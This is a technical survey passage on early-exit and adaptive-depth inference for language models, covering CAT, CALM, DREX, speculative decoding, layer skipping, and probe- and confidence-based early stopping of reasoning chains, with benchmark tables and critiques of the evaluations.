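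*Consistent Accelerated Inference via Confident Adaptive Transformers* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2021) describes CAT, which uses a gate to estimate whether an intermediate answer matches the final layer's. CAT classifies text rather than generating it. It adds an intermediate classifier and a small network after each layer of a frozen 24-layer backbone. The network takes as input a 32-number summary of the layer's representation, the classifier's answer and its probability, the margin over the second most likely class, and the answers of earlier classifiers. It is trained to output 1 if the current answer equals the final layer's and 0 otherwise, so the training texts need no labels.

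The designer chooses how often CAT's answer should match the full model's, say 90% of the time. For each held-out text, CAT records the highest score that any gate gave to an answer that differed from the final one. It adds one infinitely high score to allow for the finite sample, then sets a single threshold that 90% of the scores don't exceed. For a new text, the chance that CAT's answer differs from the full model's is then at most 10%.

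| Task | Agreement | Full model's accuracy | CAT's accuracy | Layers run, of 24 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 classes | 94.4% | 94.0% | 90.8% | 9.0 | 55% |
| News topics, 4 classes | 94.3% | 94.4% | 90.3% | 8.4 | 51% |
| Fact checking, 3 classes | 93.8% | 90.6% | 86.9% | 15.3 | 87% |

On fact checking, CAT skipped more than a third of the layers but reduced running time by only 13%. A backbone layer took 0.85 milliseconds, and the classifier and gate after it added 0.31 milliseconds.

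### When the full model is wrong

Predicting whether an early classifier agrees with the full model is different from predicting whether it is correct. Suppose the final layer misclassifies a sarcastic, negative film review as positive. If an early classifier also outputs "positive", an ideal agreement predictor saves computation by stopping there, while an ideal correctness predictor runs the remaining layers and gets the same wrong answer. If the early classifier outputs "negative", the correctness predictor stops with the right answer, while the agreement predictor continues to the final layer and gets the wrong one.

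The film-review results show some sign of this. When Schuster and colleagues replaced the gate's learned score with the classifier's confidence, agreement with the full model stayed at 94.3%, but accuracy rose from 90.8% to 91.8% and the average number of layers used rose from 9.0 to 10.3. With only two classes, each disagreement either corrects the full model or adds a mistake. About 30% of the disagreements were corrections when the gate used confidence, compared with about 21% when it used the learned score, probably because confidence is a rough estimate of correctness.

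For text generation, the usual target is still agreement with the full model, because there is usually no single correct next token. Users who choose a large model also usually want the text it would have written without stopping early.

### From classifying to writing

Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022) applied early exits to text generation in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*. Their system, CALM, used T5, a model with an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. They trained the eight-layer decoder to predict the next token after every layer.

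One experiment tested how much computation early exits could save by letting each token exit at the first layer whose top choice matched the final layer's. Summarizing news articles then took an average of 1.53 layers per token. The summaries scored 38.24 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with human summaries, compared with 38.32 for the full decoder.

A real gate makes mistakes, and in generation a mistake can affect everything after it. Schuster and colleagues replaced one token with the full model's tenth choice and let the model finish the text. The earlier the replacement, the more the text differed from the original. They therefore made the threshold stricter at the start:

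threshold at token t = 0.9λ + 0.1·e^(−τt/N),

where N is the maximum length and λ and τ are settings. (Here λ is a base threshold, not a cost weight.) With λ = 0.8 and τ = 4, the threshold falls from 0.82 at the start to 0.72 at the end.

CALM also needs a guarantee for the whole text, since users don't care about individual tokens. The designer picks a score for the text, such as ROUGE-L (scaled from 0 to 1), and a limit on how far early exits may lower it. Learn-then-Test, the risk-control method that Wynn and colleagues later used, then finds a λ that keeps the average drop within the limit with 95% confidence. The results below use a limit of 0.05 and compare two gates, one based on the margin between the two most probable tokens and the other on a linear classifier trained to predict agreement.

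| Task | Typical output | Margin: layers, speed-up | Learned: layers, speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising news | 82 tokens | 1.73, 3.53× | 2.30, 2.09× |
| English to French | 39 tokens | 1.96, 2.73× | 3.08, 1.98× |
| Answering questions | 5 tokens | 1.65, 1.63× | 2.59, 1.10× |

The margin used fewer layers, but on summaries it took about twice as many FLOPs as the full model because it scored the whole vocabulary after every layer. It was still faster because the hardware could do this scoring while running the next layer. The learned gate reduced FLOPs by a fifth. The speed-ups are estimates from timing 200 examples on a Google TPU chip.

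### Gaps in the stored keys and values

In each layer of a transformer, a new token gathers information from all earlier tokens. The layer turns each earlier token's representation into a key, which determines how relevant that token is, and a value, which holds the information it passes on. The model stores both to avoid recomputing them. If a token exits at layer 10 of 32, layers 11 to 32 have no key or value for it, but any later token that runs to layer 32 needs them.

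CALM copies the token's last representation into the skipped layers, and each of those layers computes its own keys and values from the copy. This takes far less computation than running the layers, and explains how the ideal gate above could skip so much with almost no loss. Copying the finished keys and values instead reduced ROUGE-L from 38 to 23, because each layer uses its own format for keys and values.

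Other systems handle the gaps left by skipped layers differently. *AdaDecode* (2025) starts the next token as soon as an early prediction is confident enough, and runs the skipped layers in parallel. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) considers models that repeat the same layers. These models can keep one slot per token and layer and overwrite it at each repetition, which leaves no gaps, but they may need special training to stay accurate.

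Estimates of possible savings often leave out the time needed to decide when to exit and to fill the gaps left by skipped layers. *River-LLM* (2026) estimated that per-token exits could speed up Llama 3.2 1B by 3.3 times on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with a 6% drop in accuracy, assuming that both steps take no time.

### Tokens that want to leave at different depths

A server usually writes a batch of texts at once, producing one token for each text per step, and some of those tokens are ready to exit before others. Liu, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *Batched Early-Exit LLM Inference Done Right with DREX*, measured the effect of making the whole batch exit or continue together. They used batches of 64 texts and a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained to exit early after layer 15 of 40. BBH is a set of difficult reasoning questions.

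| Rule | Tokens that exit (GSM8K / BBH) | Accuracy, GSM8K | Accuracy, BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never exit | 0% | 26.4% | 46.8% |
| Each text decoded alone | 51% / 50% | 21.6% | 43.0% |
| Exit if every token is ready | 0.5% / 0.1% | 25.2% | 46.2% |
| Exit if more than half are ready | 84% / 92% | 3.2% | 13.2% |
| Exit if any token is ready | 100% / 100% | 2.0% | 8.8% |

When 64 tokens must exit together, forcing them out before all are ready badly reduces accuracy, but waiting until every token is ready removes the savings. Even if each token independently had a 90% chance of being ready, all 64 would be ready only about 0.1% of the time.

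Running the deep layers only for the tokens that need them often saves the server little time, because much of each step is spent reading the model's weights from memory, which takes as long for one token as for fifty. With Llama 2 70B on a recent Nvidia chip, a step took 25.4 milliseconds for 16 texts and 28.1 milliseconds for 47.

DREX makes tokens that aren't ready to exit wait while the other texts continue, then runs the deep layers for all the waiting tokens together every few steps. Suppose the exit is a quarter of the way through, 90% of tokens leave there, and the deep layers run every fifth step. In five steps, an average text gains 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66 ≈ 4.1 tokens. The server reads a quarter of the weights four times and all of them once, or the equivalent of two full reads. Each text therefore gains about 2.05 tokens per full read on average, compared with 1 without exits.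 However, some users wait longer between tokens. On the 70B model, the longest pause in a text was typically 2.64 times as long as without exits.

With artificial exits that followed this pattern, DREX ran the 70B model 2.2 times as fast as ordinary decoding. That speedup includes a refinement in which a waiting text continues from the exit's guess and the next deep pass checks it. With real exits, DREX summarised news 1.58 to 1.91 times as fast and stayed within 1.4 points on ROUGE-2, a related overlap measure. On GSM8K, the early-exit models themselves lost up to 33 points of accuracy, which no batching method can fix.

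### Checking drafts with the full model

Speculative decoding avoids the loss of quality by checking every early guess. A fast drafter proposes several tokens, and the full model can check them all in one pass because the draft already fills in every position. Suppose the text is "the cat" and the draft continues "sat on the mat", but the full model would have written "sat on the sofa". The text then gains the four tokens "sat on the sofa" after one pass of the full model instead of four.

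If the model always takes its most probable token, the output is the same with or without the drafter. If it draws tokens at random, it accepts a drafted token with probability min(1, p/q), where p and q are the full model's and the drafter's probabilities for that token. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens whose probability the drafter underestimated, in proportion to p − q. *Lossless but Not Free* (2026) confirmed in tests that this procedure leaves the full model's distribution of outputs unchanged.

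The first speculative decoding papers, from 2023, used a separate small model to draft tokens, according to *Exstill* (2026). An early exit can also draft tokens, which the deep layers then check, so a wrong exit wastes time but doesn't change the text. *SpecBound* (2026) found that methods of this kind were still slower than those with a separate draft model. One reason is that a single difficult token sends the whole draft through the deep layers.

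Choosing how many tokens to draft resembles an exit decision, because a longer draft saves time only if the full model is likely to accept its last tokens. In *APEX* (2026), EAGLE-3, which drafts with a small trained add-on to the full model, ran Qwen3-8B 2.35 times as fast with drafts of 4 tokens but only 1.37 times as fast with drafts of 16. The longer drafts raised the share of drafted tokens thrown away from 66% to 98%.

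Speculative decoding saves time but not computation, since the full model still processes every token. It therefore helps less when a server is busy. Liu, Alexander and colleagues found that EAGLE-3's speed-up on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 1.25 times with 16 texts at once to 0.99 times with as many as fit in memory, while the speed-up from DREX with artificial exits rose from 1.18 to 1.79 times. With real exits and full memory, DREX was 9% to 63% faster than EAGLE-type drafters on news summaries, but EAGLE was 7% to 36% faster on the two larger models when they continued passages from books.

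Some systems relax the check to accept more draft tokens. *Faster Cascades via Speculative Decoding* (2024) checks drafts against a blend of the drafter's and the full model's probabilities. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) warns that easy tests such as GSM8K hide the distortions that looser checks introduce.

### Learned predictors in 2025 and 2026

SpecEE, by Xu and colleagues, checks for an exit at only a few likely layers and uses a drafter to reduce the computation in each check. The drafter proposes four candidates for the next token. At each chosen layer, a network with 512 hidden units takes 12 inputs, three for each candidate: its logit, its probability among the four, and the change in that probability since the previous layer. A sudden rise in one candidate's probability suggests that the model's prediction has settled. If the network's output exceeds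 0.5, the system scores the full vocabulary once and exits only if the top token is among the four.

SpecEE's predictors are again trained on whether an early layer's token matches the final layer's. Collecting about 16,000 examples per predictor took an hour on one graphics card, and training took ten minutes. On Llama 2 7B, SpecEE ran about 23 of 32 layers. Accuracy fell from 45.3% to 44.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and from 20.6% to 20.0% on GSM8K. Perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns lower probability to a text, rose by 30% on a set of chat prompts, so the loss may be larger for open-ended writing.

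The measured speed-up depends on the baseline. On an A100 graphics card, SpecEE was 1.27 times as fast as the widely used Hugging Face software, but only 1.12 times as fast as vLLM, a program built for serving models quickly. The paper's headline figure of 2.25 times includes speculative decoding. SpecEE was about 5% faster than the same speculative decoding alone.

FlexiDepth (2025) skips layers in the middle of the network instead of stopping early. A small router at each of the last 16 layers of Llama 3 8B reads the token's current representation and decides whether to run the layer or replace most of it with a small adapter. In *vSkipper* (2026), Da, Ferhatosmanoglu and Kalyvianaki found that FlexiDepth skipped an average of 8 of the 32 layers but wrote text 15% to 21% more slowly than the original model, because of the routing and because tokens in a batch needed different layers.

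They then built the same routers into SGLang, another serving program, and turned them on only when the expected saving exceeded the overhead. A skipped layer still computes its own keys and values, so the key-value cache has no gaps.

| Task | Requests completed when overloaded | Average response time near capacity | Quality, original model | Quality, with skipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +11.3% | −36.8% | 77.6% | 74.0% |
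| BBH | +7.4% | −13.6% | 67.9% | 59.5% |
| Questions about a passage | no clear change | no clear change | 76.7% | 77.7% |

Response times fell much more than throughput rose because requests wait a long time in a queue when the server is near capacity, and even slightly faster processing shortens that wait. Most of the gain on GSM8K came from skipping layers while reading the prompt. The 8-point loss on BBH is large for a 7% gain in throughput. Almost all of that loss comes from FlexiDepth, since the serving software added no measurable loss.

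*TIDE* (2026) trains small routers on a frozen model to detect when a token's representation is close to its final form. Most tokens that exited did so at the last possible checkpoint, and throughput on an A100 rose by at most 8.1%.

### Less room in newer models

These gains may be modest partly because newer models use their layers more fully. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, tested gates that were given in advance the similarity between each layer's logits and the final ones. They chose the similarity threshold that skipped the most layers while lowering accuracy by at most 5 points.

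| Model | Layers skipped, MMLU | Layers skipped, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (2023) | 4.7% | 2.1% |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 0.2% | 0.04% |
| Qwen3 8B (2025) | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b (2025) | 7.3% | 4.5% |

Wei and colleagues describe these figures as an upper bound, but SpecEE skipped about 28% of the layers of a Llama 2 7B chat model with a smaller loss on the same two tests. SpecEE needs only the top token to match, a weaker condition than similarity across the whole vocabulary. The models Wei and colleagues tested also had no classifiers trained for early exits. Training such classifiers could increase the savings.

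The comparison between generations is more informative, although gpt-oss-20b is an exception. Wei and colleagues also found that larger models are better suited to early exits, while longer pretraining and instruction tuning make models less suitable.

### Use in deployed systems

*River-LLM* reported in April 2026 that early exits in language models had been largely confined to academic research. In September 2026, Da and colleagues described vSkipper as the first system, to their knowledge, to gain speed from skipping inner layers token by token in a modern serving engine. vSkipper and DREX are research versions of open-source serving programs, and neither paper reports commercial use. Companies that sell access to language models publish little about how they run them, so some may use early exits without saying so.

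Speculative decoding is much more established than early exit. vLLM, which DREX is built on, supports it directly, and *Exstill* cites Nvidia's comparison of drafting methods. Speculative decoding is also easier to adopt because the operator doesn't have to decide how much quality to give up.

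## Reasoning models that stop when they predict their answer is right

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out a long chain of steps, often thousands of tokens, before they answer. An early exit saves computation by ending this chain sooner, but every token the model does write still runs through all the layers. An exit is possible wherever the chain has a provisional answer, either because the model has just written one or because the system has interrupted it to ask for one. The gate estimates whether that answer is good enough or whether more reasoning is worth the extra tokens.

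Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, give an example from Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The ages of two people are in the ratio 7:11 and add up to 162, and the question asks how old the older one, Allen, will be in ten years. The model reasoned for 1,060 tokens and got it right, with 109. Interrupting it earlier gave these answers:

| Tokens of reasoning | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
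|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

Stopping at 512 tokens would have halved the computation. But a gate that stops when two answers in a row agree would have stopped after 128 tokens with the wrong answer, 99, which is Allen's age now.

### A probe that predicts whether an answer is right

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained an error predictor that takes in the model's internal representation. Such a classifier is called a probe. They built its training data in four steps:

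1. The model reasoned through up to 1,000 questions from a data set. The researchers split each chain wherever a paragraph contained a phrase such as "wait", "double-check" or "alternatively".
2. Another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, extracted the answer from each piece, if it had one, and compared it with the correct answer. Pieces without an answer joined a neighbour that had one.
3. The researchers recorded the last layer's representation at the last token of each piece.
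4. The probe learned to predict from this representation whether the piece's answer was right.

The probe has at most one hidden layer, and in 15 of 24 combinations of model and data set it needed none. The six models had 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and five were trained on the written reasoning of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. The data sets were GSM8K (school maths), MATH (competition problems), AIME (a harder competition) and KnowLogic (logic puzzles). For the 8-billion-parameter model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 1,000 MATH questions gave 6,259 labelled answers, and 77% were right.

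On new questions from the same data set, this model's probe had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.84 on the three maths sets and 0.67 on the logic puzzles. Across all six models, the ECE ranged from 0.01 to 0.14. A probe's accuracy is less informative because most answers are right. One probe on GSM8K was 83% accurate but accepted nearly every answer, including most of the wrong ones.

The probes transferred better between some tasks than others. Each cell gives AUROC and then ECE for R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

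| Trained on | Tested on GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 / 0.05 | 0.80 / 0.08 | 0.69 / 0.25 | 0.56 / 0.10 |
| MATH | 0.83 / 0.04 | 0.84 / 0.03 | 0.76 / 0.28 | 0.63 / 0.08 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 / 0.17 | 0.74 / 0.19 | 0.81 / 0.31 | 0.67 / 0.07 |

Moving from MATH to AIME hardly changes how well the probe ranks answers, but its probabilities become badly wrong. They are probably too high because only about a third of this model's answers on AIME's training questions were right, compared with three quarters on MATH. Stopping at a threshold of 0.85 chosen on MATH would then mean accepting many more wrong answers on AIME.

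Zhang and colleagues tested early stopping with R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH, cutting each chain at the first answer whose score exceeded a threshold. With full reasoning, the model answered 88.6% of questions correctly. A threshold of 0.9 kept that accuracy with 19% fewer tokens, and 0.85 gave 88.2% with 24% fewer. A threshold of 0.8 gave 87.4%, compared with about 82.5% for a rule that always stopped after a fixed number of answers and used a similar number of tokens.

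The 24% saving therefore comes from one model and one data set. The researchers also cut the reasoning chains only after they were finished and Gemini had marked where the answers were. A live system would have to find the answers while the model writes. Because the probe predicts only whether the current answer is right, the model still reasons to the end on questions it cannot get right.

### Asking for a trial answer

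*Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2025) describes DEER, a method that needs no training. Whenever the model writes a word such as "Wait", which often marks a change of approach, DEER interrupts it and prompts it for a final answer. DEER then computes its confidence in this trial answer by taking the highest probability the model gave to any token at each position and averaging these values. If they are 0.99, 0.98 and 0.91 for a three-token answer, the confidence is 0.96. When the confidence exceeds a threshold, typically 0.95, the reasoning ends. Otherwise DEER discards the trial answer and the model continues reasoning.

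The table gives the averages over four tests for models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1.

| Model size | Accuracy, full reasoning | Accuracy, DEER | Tokens, full reasoning | Tokens, DEER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion | 70.5% | 74.6% | 3,785 | 2,398 |
| 14 billion | 67.6% | 69.3% | 3,850 | 2,180 |
| 7 billion | 51.9% | 57.6% | 2,871 | 2,024 |
| 1.5 billion | 34.1% | 36.9% | 3,457 | 2,389 |

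Stopping early can raise accuracy because reasoning models, like image networks, sometimes overthink and replace a right answer with a wrong one. But two of the four tests have only 30 and 40 questions, and each counts as much as the one with 500. The 7-billion-parameter model's largest gain, 12.5 points on the 40-question test, amounts to five more correct answers.

Yang, Si and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on ten benchmarks for the version published at ICLR and reported average savings of 19.1% to 80.1%. The savings may be smaller on newer models. According to *DoubtLess* (2026), DEER's own results on Qwen3-32B show only 9% to 22% fewer reasoning tokens on four maths tests, with accuracy within a point of full reasoning.

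The probe needs labelled answers and access to the model's representations, while DEER needs only output probabilities. In *Conformal Thinking*, Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026) let a selection procedure choose among stopping signals for Qwen3-8B, including DEER's confidence, the entropy of the next token, the number of tokens so far and a probe like Zhang and colleagues'. The procedure consistently picked the probe, whatever the permitted error. That probe was trained on AIME problems, so its advantage may not carry over to other kinds of question.

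### Agreement among resampled answers

Agreement between several attempts is another possible signal. In *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, Wang and Zhu (2026) cut finished reasoning chains at nine points, from 10% to 90% of their length. At each point they let the model continue freely eight times. If enough continuations reach the same answer, their system returns it.

They compared this with forcing an answer by adding a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is". At 10% of the way through the chain, at least six of Qwen3-32B's eight free continuations were right on 70% of MATH problems, but the forced answer was right on only 34%. For 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, the forced answer was 50, while all eight free continuations reached −50. This difference, called the detection–extraction gap, narrows as the chain grows, and in a smaller test it had disappeared by the halfway point.

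The table shows accuracy on 500 MATH problems, followed by the share of the main chain the model did not have to write. Qwen3 models can run with their long reasoning mode on or off.

| Rule | 32B, on | 32B, off | 8B, on | 8B, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 82% | 91% | 76% | 90% |
| Stop at the first extractable answer | 34% / 90% | 38% / 90% | 35% / 90% | 28% / 90% |
| Eight samples at all nine points | 86% / 74% | 92% / 78% | 81% / 70% | 91% / 77% |
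| Eight samples, stop at first agreement | 82% / 72% | 91% / 73% | 76% / 68% | 90% / 73% |

Stopping at the first extractable answer lowers accuracy by 41 to 62 points. Wang and Zhu conclude that any method that forces an answer has this problem. DEER's results suggest otherwise. DEER also forces answers but accepts only confident ones, and it kept its accuracy.

The gains from 82% to 86% and from 76% to 81% come from an offline simulation of the version that takes 72 samples per question. Sampling at all nine points requires 90% of the chain to be written already, so a live system could not have both the accuracy and the saving. The version that stops at the first agreement typically needs nine calls to the model and only matches the accuracy of full reasoning. It also places its checks at fractions of the chain's final length, which is unknown until the model finishes writing.

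The paper's main formula also counts how many continuations match the correct answer, which a deployed system can't know. Wang and Zhu acknowledge that a real system would have to use agreement among continuations instead. But at least six of eight continuations agreed at the 10% point on 2 of the 17 MATH problems that Qwen3-32B got wrong, and on 4 of the 10 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

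Thresholds also transferred poorly. Wang and Zhu chose each model's threshold on half of a benchmark and tested it on the other half. On MATH, four of five models needed all eight continuations to agree, while on GPQA four of five did best with five to seven. With thresholds set this way, the gains on MATH for the two models with long reasoning shrank to 1.8 and 1.2 points.

### What resampling costs

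The savings of 70% to 78% don't count the continuations. Wang and Zhu estimate that their method uses 3.1 to 5.0 times as many tokens in total as full reasoning, and they recommend it only for cutting delay when the continuations can run in parallel.

Their own measurements suggest that the method uses more tokens than full reasoning and doesn't shorten the wait. In a test on 100 MATH problems, an average of 2,163 tokens remained after the 10% point, so a full chain had about 2,400. Each free continuation took 2,276 tokens. Stopping at the 10% point and running eight continuations uses 240 + 8 × 2,276 ≈ 18,400 tokens, 7.7 times the full chain. Even if all eight run at once, the user waits for 240 + 2,276 ≈ 2,500 tokens, slightly longer than for full reasoning. Returning the answer as soon as enough continuations agree would shorten the wait somewhat.

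A probe adds almost no computation, and a DEER-style trial answer takes a few tokens if it is a number. In Dong, Qin and Shah's example, each interruption took four or five tokens.

### Errors or easy questions

Wang and Zhu also ran a control that points to a different reading of early agreement. Among MATH problems that Qwen3-32B could solve, a majority vote of eight attempts from scratch was right 87.6% of the time, and continuations from the 10% point were right 89.0% of the time. The early part of the chain had added little. Agreement there mostly indicates that the question is easy for the model. (On GPQA, voting from scratch did 14 to 20 points worse than their method, so the written reasoning mattered more.)

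Probes may have the same weakness. Suppose a model always solves 100 easy questions and always fails 100 hard ones. A probe that detects only difficulty would have an AUROC of 1, even though it has no information about how a particular attempt is going. Researchers can control for difficulty by comparing right and wrong attempts at the same question. A score that depends only on the question is the same for both attempts in every pair, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5.

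Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, ran this test on a probe for the first few tokens of a chain. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) had found that such a probe predicts whether the final answer will be right much better than entropy and length do. Bulut rebuilt it for a 7-billion-parameter model using 256 attempts at each of 128 MATH problems. After four tokens, its AUROC was 0.849 across problems but 0.496, no better than chance, within the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong attempts. A probe trained on differences between attempts at the same problem reached only 0.556 on average.

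Bulut also scored 192,315 chains from DeepSeek-R1 solely by how often the model's other attempts at the same problem succeeded. The scores had an AUROC of 0.873, within the range that papers on probes report.

The problem also affects confidence. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) reports that a score based on the model's logits had an AUROC of 0.801 for attempts at different questions, but 0.583 for attempts at the same question.

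Zhang and colleagues' probe differs in that it reads the representation just after an answer appears. Bulut predicts that the same controls would substantially weaken its results, but hasn't tested this. Zhang and colleagues' data would allow a test, since many chains contain both right and wrong answers to the same question. The test would also have to account for position, because later answers in a chain are probably right more often.

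Other results suggest that probes detect more than difficulty, though not always much more:

- Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, used a 2.6-billion-parameter model that repeats its layers. From the first 48 tokens of reasoning, a probe scored the right answer above the wrong one in 74% of 73 pairs from the same logic question. A language model that read only the text did about as well, and the result on GSM8K was inconclusive.
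- Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found that wrong attempts looked worse to their probe than right attempts at the same problem for four ordinary language models. For the one reasoning model they tested, with only 14 usable problems, the difference was not significant and pointed the other way.
- *Auditing the Judge* (2026) split MATH by difficulty level for three models. A probe beat a language model acting as judge in all 15 groups, so its advantage isn't confined to easy problems.

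A difficulty detector can still save tokens by stopping early on easy questions. That alone would beat the rule Zhang and colleagues used for comparison, which stops every question after the same number of answers. But the gate can't use the detector to identify when a wrong provisional answer has become a right one.

### Information that the model does not act on

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models encode whether an answer is right but don't use this information, since they keep writing after the probe is confident. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a probe could read the model's final answer from the first step while the model kept writing about needing to recall the term.

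Yuan and colleagues tested whether the information could improve the answers themselves. Their probe had an AUROC of 0.95 on Qwen2.5-3B. When the model rated its own confidence out of 5, it gave 4.55 on average to wrong solutions and 4.87 to right ones, so the ratings concealed most of what the probe could detect. They then tried to put the signal to use:

- Shifting the model's representations away from the direction that the probe associates with errors changed accuracy by between −6 and +4 points.
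- Choosing among 12 solutions by probe score gave 62% accuracy, compared with 75% for a majority vote.
- Asking the model to try again lowered accuracy by 3 points.
- Mixing in representations from a correct solution in equal parts reduced accuracy to zero, because the text became incoherent.

"Knowing" is therefore a loose description. A classifier trained on labelled answers can extract the information, but these experiments provide no evidence that the model itself uses it. The classifier may also be detecting something other than correctness. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, examined answers that the model had confidently misjudged and found that probes often ranked wrong answers the model endorsed above right answers it rejected. A gate that relied on such a probe would stop when the model was confident in a wrong answer, which is the error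 it most needs to catch.

### Limits with a guarantee

A gate outside the model can still use an imperfect signal if the designer limits the harm from its mistakes. *Conformal Thinking* applies the high-probability version of risk control that Jazbec and colleagues used for early-exit networks. The model stops and answers if the signal rises above an upper threshold, and gives up if it falls below a lower one, which can rise as the chain gets longer. The lower threshold is meant for questions the model can't solve. It saved many tokens when half or fewer of the questions were solvable, but barely helped when three quarters were. With 50 held-out questions and 40 random splits, the error on new questions stayed within the limit, while thresholds chosen without correcting for sample size often led to an error above it.

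A long chain offers many chances to stop wrongly. If each of 20 checks had an independent 1% chance of a false stop, the chance of at least one would be 18%. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) accumulates evidence along the chain so that its error guarantee holds wherever the reasoning stops, and it needs no held-out set. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) offers a simpler guarantee, that its length limit cuts off at most a chosen share of well-posed questions. With 99 held-out chains and a share of 5%, the limit is the length of the 95th shortest chain.

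Dong, Qin and Shah tested whether a learned gate saves more tokens than giving every question the same token budget. Their gate was a small classifier trained to predict when stopping early would lose a question, meaning that full reasoning gets it right and early stopping gets it wrong. Both methods had to keep the share of lost questions under the same limit. Over 15 combinations of model and task, the gate saved 22.7% of tokens and the fixed budget saved 20.5%. With Qwen3-32B on GSM8K, the gate saved 17 percentage points more than the fixed budget, but on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, it saved 14.3 points less. Most savings reported for early stopping are measured only against full reasoning, so a fixed budget would probably achieve part of them.

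A learned signal may hold up better than a fixed cutoff when the questions change. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), a probe that detects when the model's answer settles lost less accuracy on every new data set than cutting each chain at a fixed fraction of its length. In Dong, Qin and Shah's tests, the guarantee did not carry over to new benchmarks. Gates set on one benchmark and used on another lost more than the permitted 5% of questions in 18 of 44 pairs. Resetting the gates with labelled questions from the new benchmark brought the loss back under 5% in every pair.
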